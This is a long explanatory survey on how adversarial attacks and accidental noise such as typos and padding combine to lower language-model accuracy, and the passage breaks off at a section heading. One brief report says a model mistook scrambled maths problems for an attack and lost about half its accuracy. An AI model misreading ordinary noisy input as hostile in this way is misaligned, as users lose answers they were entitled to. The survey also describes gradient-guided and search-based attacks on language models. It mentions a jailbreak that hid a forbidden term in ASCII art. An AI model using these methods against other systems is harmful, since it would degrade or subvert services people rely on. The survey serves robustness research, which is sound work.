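# How much adversarial perturbations and small input changes together degrade language model output

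## What adversarial perturbations and small input changes are, and how their effects can combine

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. A typo, a stray space or a reworded sentence in the prompt can turn a right answer into a wrong one, even when a human reader would see the same question. An edit chosen deliberately to cause errors can do the same. Researchers have mostly studied accidental noise and deliberate attacks separately, but both can occur in one prompt. For example, a customer's hurried message may contain typos and a pasted passage that a third party wrote to mislead the model. How much worse does the answer get when both are present, and can that be predicted from the effect of each alone?

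### How one letter changes several tokens

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list (the vocabulary). A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a row of values that represents the token in all later computation. From the sequence of vectors, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token. An altered token in the prompt is therefore part of the input at every step of the answer.

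Most tokenizers give common strings their own token and split rare ones, and a typo turns a common string into a rare one. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) shows this with "doctor" misspelled as "doctro". The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o has a single token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while that of Meta's Llama 3.2 splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". In both cases, the input no longer contains the vector for "doctor", and the model has to recover the word from fragments that also appear in unrelated words. A byte-level tokenizer, such as that of Google's ByT5, produces the same six units for both spellings, with the last two swapped.

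Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens across five families of tokenizers, while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. To test whether this change in tokens causes the harm, they trained four models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are, then replaced a tenth of the characters at random. The model that works on single characters kept 70% of its score on unaltered text, while the three with ordinary tokenizers kept 49–55%.

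Tokenization explains only part of the damage. Tao and colleagues found that a word-level edit shifts a model's internal representation about three times as far as a character-level edit that disturbs the tokens by the same amount. Altıntaş and colleagues report that changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week made 6 of the 14 models they tested fail, although both words exist as single tokens. The number of altered tokens is therefore only a rough guide to the damage.

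### Two kinds of change

A small input change is an edit made without regard to the model's response and meant to leave the task the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts such edits by the part of the prompt they touch. Some alter characters and words (typos, extra spaces, words run together). Others pad the beginning or end of the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks, add context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, or paraphrase the question. Every such edit should keep the correct answer the same and preserve the information needed to find it. Even a strong model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost roughly 2% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, from typos alone.

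An adversarial perturbation is an edit or addition that somebody chooses, usually by search, because it makes the output worse. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes inputs "maliciously designed to cause poor performance". One of its examples is a news sentence about the South African township of Soweto marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". A classifier labeled it world news with 57% confidence. After the attack changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier labeled it science and technology with 95% confidence.

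Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, write the search as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta \in C} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here x is the original text, δ the edit, f the model and y the correct answer. L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from y. C is the set of edits the attacker may use, for instance "at most three changed letters". The attacker searches C for the edit that produces the highest loss. A small input change is an edit chosen from C at random.

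So nobody can tell from the text alone whether a change was adversarial or accidental, since a careless typist can also produce "mooP". A tester who tries a hundred random typos and keeps the most damaging one has carried out a search, even if each typo looks accidental. To measure how much choosing the edit adds to the damage, experimenters compare it with a matched random control, which is a random edit of the same size at the same position. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this control on six small models from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families and found that the chosen token substitutions disrupted the output more than the random ones in all six.

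Researchers use these terms loosely. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge "a slight abuse of terminology" in using "adversarial prompt" for both ordinary users' mistakes and deliberate attacks. A figure for "adversarial" damage means little unless the reader knows how the experimenters chose the edits.

### What the attacker knows and controls

How well an attacker can search for adversarial perturbations depends on how much they know about the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, which assume little or none, with a range of gray-box cases in between.

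With the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) an attacker can compute gradients, which indicate how fast the loss would rise if a given part of the input changed. *HotFlip* uses them to rank single-letter replacements. The estimated gain from replacing letter a by letter b at some position is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

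where J is the loss and the two terms are its sensitivity to having b or a in that place. A single run of the model forwards and one backwards give this estimate for every letter at every position, where trial and error would need a separate run for each candidate. To combine several edits, the method keeps the most promising partial sets at each step and extends those (a beam search).

An attacker who can only send prompts and read the replies has to try edits and compare the results. This is easier if the service also returns its confidence in each answer, because the attacker can then see when an edit lowers confidence in the right answer without changing the reply. An attacker who cannot query the target at all can search on a different model and hope that the result carries over, which researchers call transfer. Zhu and colleagues used transfer on GPT-4, reusing prompts that had worked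 against ChatGPT because running the search on GPT-4 would have cost too much. Few real attackers have the weights of a commercial model. The main reason to study the white-box case anyway, which NIST gives, is that it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face.

The other limit is which part of the prompt the attacker can change. Zhu and colleagues split the input into an instruction ("classify this review as positive or negative") and a sample (the review). An edit to the sample spoils one answer, but an operator may reuse one instruction for thousands of samples, so an edit to the instruction can spoil all of their answers. The attacker therefore looks for the instruction edit with the highest total loss over the whole dataset. Some attackers can only append text. The location of an edit also matters when effects combine, since a user's typos and an attacker's edit may fall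 in the same word or in separate parts of the prompt.

### Lower quality and forbidden content

Attackers also have different aims. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) distinguish untargeted attacks, which only make a translation worse, from attacks that remove a particular word from the translation or replace it with another. Another aim, now prominent with general-purpose models, is to get the model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. NIST treats the protections against misuse as a separate attack surface. In one of its examples, a prompt draws a forbidden term in ASCII art, as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot gives harmful information that it withholds when the term appears in plain English.

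Research on getting models to answer forbidden questions uses some of the same search methods but measures a different outcome. A model that answers a forbidden question fluently and correctly has failed on safety, but its output is no less correct. Success rates from that research therefore don't measure degradation, which is the drop in output quality from the clean prompt to the changed one. Output quality can mean the share of correct answers, the share of instructions followed or a judge's rating, as long as the same measure is used for both prompts.

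### From translation to prompts

NIST traces research on deliberately misleading inputs to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to find such inputs for neural networks. This method suited images because pixel values can be changed by tiny amounts, whereas text can only be changed by whole letters or words.

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested translation models on spelling errors chosen without access to the models' gradients. They collected misspellings that people had made, from sources such as Wikipedia edit histories and learners' essays, and put them into the source text wherever they had one for the word, which in German was about 40% of words. One German-to-English system fell from 30.0 to 12.7 BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human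 translation. When they instead replaced one letter in every word with its neighbour on the keyboard, the system scored 3.0.

*HotFlip* presents an attack that changes far less of the text. On average, it needed to alter only about 4% of the characters to make the news classifier choose a wrong label with at least 50% confidence. Human readers' median accuracy fell only slightly on the altered texts, from 87.5% to 85.7%.

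In untargeted attacks on translation, choosing edits by gradient did little more damage than choosing them at random. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou edited every word they could using each method. For German, replacing letters at random left a BLEU score of 6.9, and replacing them by gradient left 4.5. When they swapped neighbouring letters instead, random edits were slightly more harmful (4.7 against 4.9). A random typo in every word had already ruined the translation, so choosing the edits more carefully could do little further damage. Gradients were more useful when the attacker had a specific goal, such as deleting one word from the translation while leaving the rest intact. They concluded that the untargeted setting is a poor test of an attack on a system this fragile. Tests of combined changes can have a similar problem, because if either change alone brings quality close to the lowest possible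 score, the effect of adding the other can't be measured.

By 2023, one general model could follow written instructions to do tasks that had previously needed many specialised models. Zhu and colleagues attacked the instruction instead of the sample. Using attack methods that earlier researchers had designed for single samples, they built 4,788 altered prompts covering 13 datasets, from sentiment analysis to mathematics.

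### Four conditions and three outcomes

Comparing clean text with typos gives the cost of typos, and comparing clean text with an attack gives the cost of the attack. Neither comparison, nor the two side by side, gives the cost of an attack on a prompt that also contains typos. For that an experimenter has to score the same questions under four conditions:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **No small change** | Clean prompt | Attack only |
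| **Small change** | Small change only | Both (the combined condition) |

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on clean prompts, 76 when the prompts contain typos, and 60 under an adversarial attack. The typos lower the score by 4 points and the attack lowers it by 20. If these effects add, the two together should lower the score by 24 points, to 56. The interaction is the difference between 56 and the score measured when both are present.

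| Outcome | Clean | Small change only | Attack only | Both | Fall from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The damages add up | 80 | 76 | 60 | 56 | 24 |
| One amplifies the other | 80 | 76 | 60 | 45 | 35 |
| One cancels part of the other | 80 | 76 | 60 | 66 | 14 |

The first row is what we would expect if the typos and the attack caused errors on different questions and did not interact. In the second row, the model answers at least 11 questions correctly under the typos alone and under the attack alone, but incorrectly under both. That could happen if each change reduces the model's margin in favor of the right answer, but only both together eliminate it.

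In the third row, adding typos to the attacked prompts raises the score from 60 to 66. Tokenization may explain this. The attacker searched for a particular string because of the tokens it produces, and a typo inside that string changes how the tokenizer splits it, so the model no longer receives the tokens that did the harm. A smaller gap between the predicted and actual loss can occur simply because the two sets of lost questions overlap. If the 4 questions lost to typos are all among the 20 lost to the attack, the combined score is 60 rather than the predicted 56, even though the typos have not reduced the attack's effect.

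The result also depends on whether the attacker searches for an edit before or after the typos are added. An attacker who searches on the clean prompt and cannot foresee the typos may end up in the third row. An attacker who searches on the prompt with the typos already in it can pick an edit that works with those typos. Both experiments belong in the same cell of the table, but they can give different numbers.

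## Choosing the small changes and measuring what each costs alone

To fill in the "small change only" cell of the four-condition table, an experimenter has to choose a change and decide how much of it to apply. The change should match something users do. The experimenter also has to measure the loss of accuracy at exactly the strength used in the combined condition, because the prediction for that condition adds this loss to the loss from the attack. In published tests, the loss from a single small change ranges from nothing to about half of a model's correct answers. Much of that range comes from how the experimenters set up the test.

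### The families and their settings

Romanou and colleagues publish the default settings for each of their four families of small change:

| Family | Ordinary use it stands for | Default strength in *Brittlebench* |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and spacing | Hurried typing, or text copied from a badly formatted document | A 50% chance of a typo for each word; a 10% chance of 1–10 extra spaces after each character; a 30% chance of splitting or merging each word |
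| Padding with symbols | Stray characters around pasted text | Five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end |
| Added context | Users who describe themselves or their feelings | One persona, emotional phrase or explanatory rewording |
| Paraphrase | Different people asking the same thing | One rewrite by GPT-4o, changing the vocabulary, the sentence structure or anything it likes |

An experimenter can set the amount of typos or padding numerically, but added context, such as a persona, is harder to grade because it has no natural unit. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) graded it by appending a single word to each question and ranking the words by their score on an automatic toxicity scale. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 59% of the unaltered questions correctly, 60% with a polite word such as "kindly" at the end, and 47% with a strong insult. But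 an unrelated word such as "banana" lowered the score to 46%, so rudeness can't be the whole explanation. In these tests, each model had to answer in a single token. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

The simplest way to simulate typos is to replace letters at random, but people rarely make that kind of error. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) instead reproduced the errors typists make. Across five open models and six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), hitting a neighbouring key lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points and replacing a letter at random lowered it by 3.6, so random replacement only slightly overstates the harm from real typing errors. Dictation did more harm. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps to solve, accuracy fell by 5.7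 points with a conversational transcript of the question. It fell by 26.3 points with a version that imitated dictation software by compressing the user's words, though the compression may have changed the meaning of some questions.

Typing errors differ between languages. French typists leave out apostrophes and accents. Japanese typists enter sounds and choose characters from a list of suggestions, so they often pick the wrong character with the right sound. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) compares these errors with replaced characters on JMMLU, a Japanese counterpart of MMLU. The models averaged 56.3% on clean questions, 55.8% with wrong characters of the same sound, and 49.4% with replaced characters. A typo generator designed for English would have missed the typical Japanese errors and overstated the damage.

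### Single-change results from *Brittlebench*

Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, applied each change separately to eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice, including MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA. The other two, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, require the model to write out a solution. They tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it did very little working-out before answering.

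The table shows how many points some of these models lost on the multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues report the losses as percentages, but each is the difference between two scores.

| Model | Clean score | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
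| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Each figure is the loss from the most harmful change in its family. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 6.49-point loss came from inserted runs of spaces, while typos caused a loss of 4.28 points and spaces around punctuation only 0.19. Typos harmed GPT-5 most. Keeping the worst of six changes is a small search, so these figures overstate the loss an ordinary user would see. Averaged over all six typing and spacing changes, the loss is 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5. Predicting a combined effect requires the figure for the specific change tested rather than the family's maximum.

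Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt caused the largest loss in the table, reducing Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.48% to 21.87%. Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would score about as well. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the same padding left the model at 10.67%, well below guessing. The scoring program counted only answers inside a special tag, so the model was probably failing to give its answer in the required form, whether or not it had understood the question. Larger models weren't reliably more robust, since the quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score by more than twice as much as Qwen3 4B's.

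Paraphrasing lowered most models' scores by less than 1.2 points, but it raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 1.8 to 3.2 points, which the table records as a loss of zero. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust to rewording, or that GPT-4o may have rewritten the questions in a more standard style that is easier for other models. If GPT-4o did so, the small losses are weak evidence of how well models handle rewording by people.

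GPT-5 is the exception, losing 4.6 to 5.7 points from the three kinds of paraphrase. It also lost 3.7 points from extra space around punctuation alone and 4.0 from a persona. These edits are very different but the losses are similar, so part of each loss may have a common cause unrelated to the edits. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, so they can't separate the effect of a change from variation between runs. Hu and colleagues checked this variation by scoring the same clean prompts twice, and 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Such changes go in both directions and largely cancel in an average, but they make small differences hard to interpret.

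Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open models on each task before and after every change, to see whether a small change alters which model looks best. A single change altered the order in 63% of cases, but that figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores. The rank correlation is more informative because it also reflects how far models move. It equals 1 when the order stays the same, 0.94 when two neighbours in a list of six swap places, and 0.66 when one model falls three places. Spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, so the order barely changed. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks gave 0.63 to 0.67, enough to mislead someone choosing a model from a leaderboard.

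### Why other studies find much smaller or larger losses

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, measured much smaller losses in French. They made a lightly and a heavily altered version of each of 4,200 questions. In the heavy version, about 5% of words lacked an apostrophe, or about 10% lacked accents or contained a keyboard typo. The heavy versions lowered the scores of six models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families by 0.63 to 1.79 points overall. Keyboard typos did the most harm of the three errors, lowering scores by 0.89 to 4.02 points.

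Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, report one of the largest losses. They inserted an invisible character after every character of GSM8K problems, a method meant to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. With reasoning off, the accuracy of Qwen3-30B fell from 0.941 to 0.434. The similarly sized Qwen3-32B lost less than one point in the French test, so model family is unlikely to explain the gap. The amount of noise is a more obvious explanation, since the insertions altered every word and the French edits altered at most about one word in ten.

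The loss also depends on the task. Yu and colleagues gave each model a set of possible answers and took the one to which it assigned the highest probability. The options contain clues, and a badly formatted reply can't lower the score. On GSM8K, the model has to work out the answer itself, and one misread quantity can make every later step wrong. Averaged over all the changes that Hu and colleagues tested, the loss was 1.1 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but 4.3 on GSM8K and 5.3 on HumanEval. Code can also fail when the reasoning behind it is right. When Romanou and colleagues split words in the prompt, the models copied the splits into their code and wrote lines such as "return numbe r", which a computer can't run.

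With typos, the loss also depends on whether they can fall on numbers. Yu and colleagues left numbers unchanged, as did Hu and colleagues. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allowed typos in numbers in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. Swapping two digits turns 48 into 84, so a model that solves the altered problem correctly still gives the wrong answer to the original. Of the GSM8K problems that a model had solved without typos, 77% went wrong when a swap hit a number and 33% when it didn't. In a separate test, the researchers swapped letters either in the part of a problem that mattered or in an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The loss was 21.0 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

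This difference in method may explain why two studies of similar models got different results for light typing errors. Hu and colleagues found almost no loss until about 12% of the words contained a typo. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that keyboard errors in 10% of the words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.8% to 51.8%. Some of that 18-point drop is not degradation, because the question had changed.

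The measured loss can vary widely even within one study. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues report two further results for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with keyboard errors in 10% of the words. Accuracy fell from 69.4% to 64.2% in one and from 80% to 42% in the other. With the earlier result, the losses are 5, 18 and 38 points for the same model, benchmark and error rate. The three experiments used samples of different sizes, but sampling alone could hardly explain such a spread, so some other detail of the set-up probably differed too. An experimenter should therefore measure how much the small change alone reduces accuracy on the same questions and with the same prompt template as the attack, rather than use a figure from another experiment.

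### How the loss grows with the amount of noise

A dose-response curve plots the score against the amount of noise. Tao and colleagues fit such curves with the formula

$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)} = A e^{-k\varepsilon} + (1-A)$$

Here ε is the share of characters or words that the experimenter alters, ρ(ε) is the score at that share, and ρ(0) is the clean score. A is the fraction of the score that noise can remove, and k describes how quickly that fraction falls. For nine models that judge whether sentences are similar, A was close to 1. k was about 1.5 for every model when the experimenters deleted words, but ranged from 5.7 to 8.7 when they replaced characters. Deleting 10% of words therefore leaves about 86% of the clean score, while replacing 10% of characters leaves 42% to 57%, depending on the model.

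Tao and colleagues attribute the wider spread for typos to tokenization, because each tokenizer splits a misspelled word differently, while deleting a word leaves the other tokens intact in every model. They found the same pattern in 18 language models when they measured how far noise shifted the predicted probabilities of the next token. Curves for deleted words, unlike curves for typos, can therefore be a fair guide to an untested model.

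A 10% noise rate affects many more words when it applies to characters than when it applies to words. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing at least one error. The concentration of errors also matters. Hu and colleagues found that three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as one error in each of 50%, although the second text contains nearly as many errors. A reader can usually recognise a word with one wrong letter but may not recognise one with three.

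The formula falls most steeply at the start, while Hu and colleagues found a flat stretch followed by a steep drop, of as much as 39.7 points on GSM8K once every word contained an error. These results are compatible because Tao and colleagues tracked similarity scores and probabilities, which shift a little with every disturbance, whereas accuracy changes only when a different answer ranks first. Yu and colleagues give an example in which removing accents from a French arithmetic question lowered the probability that Qwen3-14B assigned to the right option. The model still chose that option in the lightly altered version but switched to a wrong one in the heavily altered version. In all six of their models, most answers that turned wrong were on questions where the top two options had been close from the beginning. Typos that don't lower accuracy may therefore still reduce the model's margin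 against an attack.

*Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) includes GSM8K scores, in per cent, at four typo rates:

| Typo rate | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.8 | 95.5 | 87.2 | 76.9 |
| 0.1 | 95.5 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 74.2 |
| 0.4 | 94.3 | 92.2 | 79.0 | 69.2 |
| 0.7 | 91.0 | 88.9 | 68.1 | 58.1 |

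At a rate of 0.1, the four models look similarly robust, with losses between 1.3 and 2.7 points. At 0.7, the two small models lose about 19 points each and the two large ones about 6. Multiplying the loss at 0.1 by seven to predict the loss at 0.7 would give too low a figure for Qwen2.5 7B (14.7 points, against an actual 19.1) and too high a figure for GPT-5.2 (9.1, against 5.8). Rates also aren't comparable between studies. Llama 3 8B lost about as much here at 0.7 as Llama 3.1 8B lost with errors in 10% of the words in the main experiment by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues.

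Accuracy also has a floor, near the score a model would get by guessing. PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, offers two answers per question, so guessing earns 50%. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues put keyboard errors in 30% of the words, the four open models they tested scored between 45% and 51%, which leaves no room to measure the effect of an added attack. A hard benchmark can hide the effect of noise in the same way. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that small models' accuracy fell steadily on MMLU as typos increased but showed no clear pattern on GPQA. The paper attributes this to GPQA's difficulty outweighing the effect of the typos. A model that is mostly guessing would produce the same result.

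Other kinds of noise don't give smooth curves. When Romanou and colleagues increased the padding on two large open models, extra spaces and line breaks made little difference, but quotation marks caused sharp drops at higher counts. In one case, more noise did less harm. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted one letter A after every character of GSM8K problems, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than when they inserted two. The tokenizer had been merging the single A with its neighbours into misleading tokens, and the anomaly disappeared when the researchers made it treat every character separately.

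Splitting words into small pieces does little harm by itself, at least to larger models. When Zhuo and colleagues fed Qwen3-30B clean problems one character per token, its accuracy fell only from 0.941 to 0.914. Llama 3.1 8B's fell further, from 0.828 to 0.696. The form of the pieces seems to matter more than their number. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues imitated the errors of software that reads scanned documents, which confuses characters of similar shape. These errors broke up more words than swapped letters did, yet they lowered Llama 3.3 70B's GSM8K score by only 4 points, compared with 16 for the swaps. The researchers suggest that scanning errors produce fragments that were already in the model's training data. The comparison used 100 questions per condition, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

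Neither the error rate nor the number of broken tokens reliably predicts how much a small change lowers the score, so an experimenter has to measure the drop at several strengths. For a test that will add an attack, the useful strengths are those that measurably lower the score but leave it well above chance.

### Reasoning and newer models

Many recent models can write out their reasoning at length before answering, and users or developers can often turn this on or off. Studies disagree on whether it protects against typos. Hu and colleagues report that letting a model reason first recovered nearly all of the loss from typing errors, though not the loss from dictated text. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning made the loss from typos larger for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026. Keyboard errors in 10% of the words lowered its average score on four benchmarks by 9.3 points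 with reasoning off and by 14.7 with reasoning set to high.

The treatment of numbers may again be part of the reason, because reasoning cannot recover a quantity that the prompt no longer contains. It can't be the whole reason, since the largest loss from keyboard errors with reasoning on, 23 points, came on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. However, they used only 100 questions per benchmark, so a gap of about five points between the two modes could partly be chance. The mode matters for *Brittlebench* because it ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its results don't show the model's best performance.

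All of these figures come from models released before the second half of 2026. The French results and those of Zhuo and colleagues mostly come from open models of 2025, and many of the other small-model results come from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generation of 2024. The newest model, GPT-5.4, lost 9.3 points to keyboard errors and 5.0 to swapped letters with reasoning off. GPT-4o, released two years earlier, lost 8.0 and 6.0 in the same test. GPT-5.4 scored 3 points higher on clean input but was not correspondingly more robust to typos.

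## Choosing the adversarial changes and measuring what each costs alone

The experimenter measures the loss from typos at a chosen rate. In the "attack only" cell of the four-condition table, the loss also depends on how well the attacker searches for damaging changes. In one experiment described below, the same model scored 49% on a test under one attack and 3% under another.

### An attack as a search

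*TextAttack* (2020), which presents a software framework for attacking language models, divides an attack into four parts. A goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded, for instance by making the model's answer wrong. A transformation generates possible edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym. Constraints filter out edits that break the grammar or change the sentence's meaning too much. A search method then selects which of the remaining edits to try on the model.

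*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines the search space as the set of altered texts that the transformation and constraints together allow. One attack can do more harm than another because its space contains more harmful edits or because it searches more effectively. Distinguishing these two causes requires comparing attacks within the same space.

There are usually too many possible edits to try them all. A 50-word question with ten possible replacements per word has 500 one-word edits and 122,500 two-word edits. So an attack also needs a budget, usually a maximum number of queries to the model. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) limits the same attack to 200 queries per text when generating training examples, where speed matters, and to 2,000 when evaluating a model.

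Three kinds of edit are common in attacks that lower output quality:

| Kind of edit | What the attacker does | Main difficulty for measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Word or token substitution | Replaces parts of the question | The replacement may change the question |
| Short optimised prefix | Puts a few tokens, often meaningless, before the question | The strongest searches need the model's weights |
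| Distractor | Adds a readable sentence that is irrelevant or misleading | The sentence may turn out to be relevant after all |

A good distractor is hard to write. The instructions for generating distractors in *Lost in the Noise* (2026) require text that fits the problem's topic and style and makes the problem more confusing without changing the correct answer.

### Seven attacks on instructions in 2023

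*PromptRobust*, by Zhu and colleagues, was an early attempt to compare kinds of edit on general-purpose models. It applied seven existing attacks to the instruction and reported the average performance drop rate, which is the drop in score divided by the clean score. The two attacks that replace words lowered performance by 31% and 33% (the paper's introduction gives 39% for word-level attacks). The two that introduce typos lowered it by 17% and 21%, instructions imitating the English of speakers of six other languages by 22%, and the two attacks that append irrelevant text by 11% and 12%.

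The attacks involved very different amounts of searching, so this ranking does not show that appended text is less dangerous than replaced words. Generating an adversarial prompt took about 100 passes through the dataset on average, but one of the appending attacks just added stock phrases such as "and true is true".

The drop rates also compare attacked instructions only with clean ones. Zhu and colleagues wrote ten instructions of each type and attacked the three that scored best. Almost any rewording of an instruction chosen for its high score is likely to lower that score, so some of the loss would probably have occurred without an attack. A control using matched random changes would have shown how much of the loss this explains.

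The drop in score varied more between models than between attacks. Vicuna, an open chatbot, lost 69% of its clean score, Llama 2 lost 51%, ChatGPT 18% and GPT-4 8%. GPT-4 was tested only on prompts transferred from ChatGPT, so its 8% doesn't show how well it would have withstood attacks optimized against it directly. Including three worked examples in the prompt reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%. All of these models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

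### Chosen tokens against random tokens

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues published a comparison with the control that *PromptRobust* lacked. They took 300 passages from Wikipedia articles and picked 5% or 30% of the token positions in each at random. At each position, the attack used gradients to shortlist the 50 tokens that seemed likely to raise the loss most. It then tried each one on the model and kept the one that raised the loss most, or kept the original token if none raised it. For the control, they replaced the token at every position the attack had changed with one drawn at random from the vocabulary. An attacker who also chose the positions could presumably do more damage.

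They measured the damage in two ways. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) describes how badly the model predicts a text:

$$\text{NLL} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\log\frac{1}{p_1} + \log\frac{1}{p_2} + \dots + \log\frac{1}{p_T}\right)$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first token, p₂ the probability that it gives to the second after reading the first, and so on. A higher value means worse prediction. Output divergence compares the continuation that the model writes after the clean text, y, with the one it writes after the altered text, ŷ:

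$$\text{Output divergence} = \frac{\text{EditDistance}(y, \hat{y})}{\max(|y|, |\hat{y}|)}$$

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one continuation into the other. The result is 0 if the two are identical and approaches 1 as they have less in common.

In the table, the first number in each pair is for chosen tokens and the second for random ones.

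| Model | NLL, 30% edited | Output divergence, 30% edited | Output divergence, 5% edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.03 / 8.52 | 0.64 / 0.57 | 0.25 / 0.18 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 9.87 / 8.41 | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.25 / 0.18 |
| GPT-2 Large | 10.68 / 8.35 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.24 / 0.18 |
| GPT-2 XL | 10.34 / 8.29 | 0.62 / 0.58 | 0.24 / 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 10.09 / 8.87 | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.26 / 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.80 / 8.61 | 0.62 / 0.57 | 0.24 / 0.18 |

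GPT-2's NLL on clean text was 3.92, which means it gave the actual next token a typical probability of about 1 in 50. Random tokens reduced this to about 1 in 5,000, and chosen tokens to about 1 in 62,000. With the chosen tokens, GPT-2 predicted slightly worse than if it had given all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability.

Most of the damage did not depend on which tokens the attacker chose. Random tokens account for about two-thirds of the rise in GPT-2's NLL and almost nine-tenths of its output divergence. In the 2018 translation experiments, too, random edits left little for an attacker to add. The choice mattered relatively more when there were fewer edits. With either 5% or 30% of tokens edited, choosing the tokens raised GPT-2's divergence by 0.07, but the random baseline was 0.18 at 5% and 0.57 at 30%. In the other five models, the gap between chosen and random tokens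 was wider at 5% than at 30%. A test meant to isolate the attacker's contribution should therefore use few edits.

Output divergence is better evidence here than NLL. The attack maximises NLL, so a rise in NLL shows mainly that the search worked. The definition also allows NLL to be measured on the altered text, in which case an attacker can raise it just by inserting improbable tokens that the model then has to predict. Divergence rose in all six models even though the attack did not optimise it.

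The sizes of these effects may not carry over to current assistants. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest of the six models has about 1.5 billion parameters (learned numbers), far fewer than a current commercial model. All six are base models, which continue a text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The experiment also had no questions with correct answers. It measured output divergence, which counts a harmless rewording as change but would barely register one wrong digit in a long solution. Finally, replacing 30% of the tokens, even at random, destroys much of a passage's meaning, which a fair test of question answering would have to preserve.

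Newer models can also fail in ways that GPT-2 can't, because GPT-2 is a base model with no safety training to misfire. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 fixed alterations to competition mathematics problems. Two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47% of their accuracy on average, while commercial models mostly did much better. But Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, which the paper attributes to the model mistaking scrambled text for an attack.

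### Replacing one word in a mathematics problem

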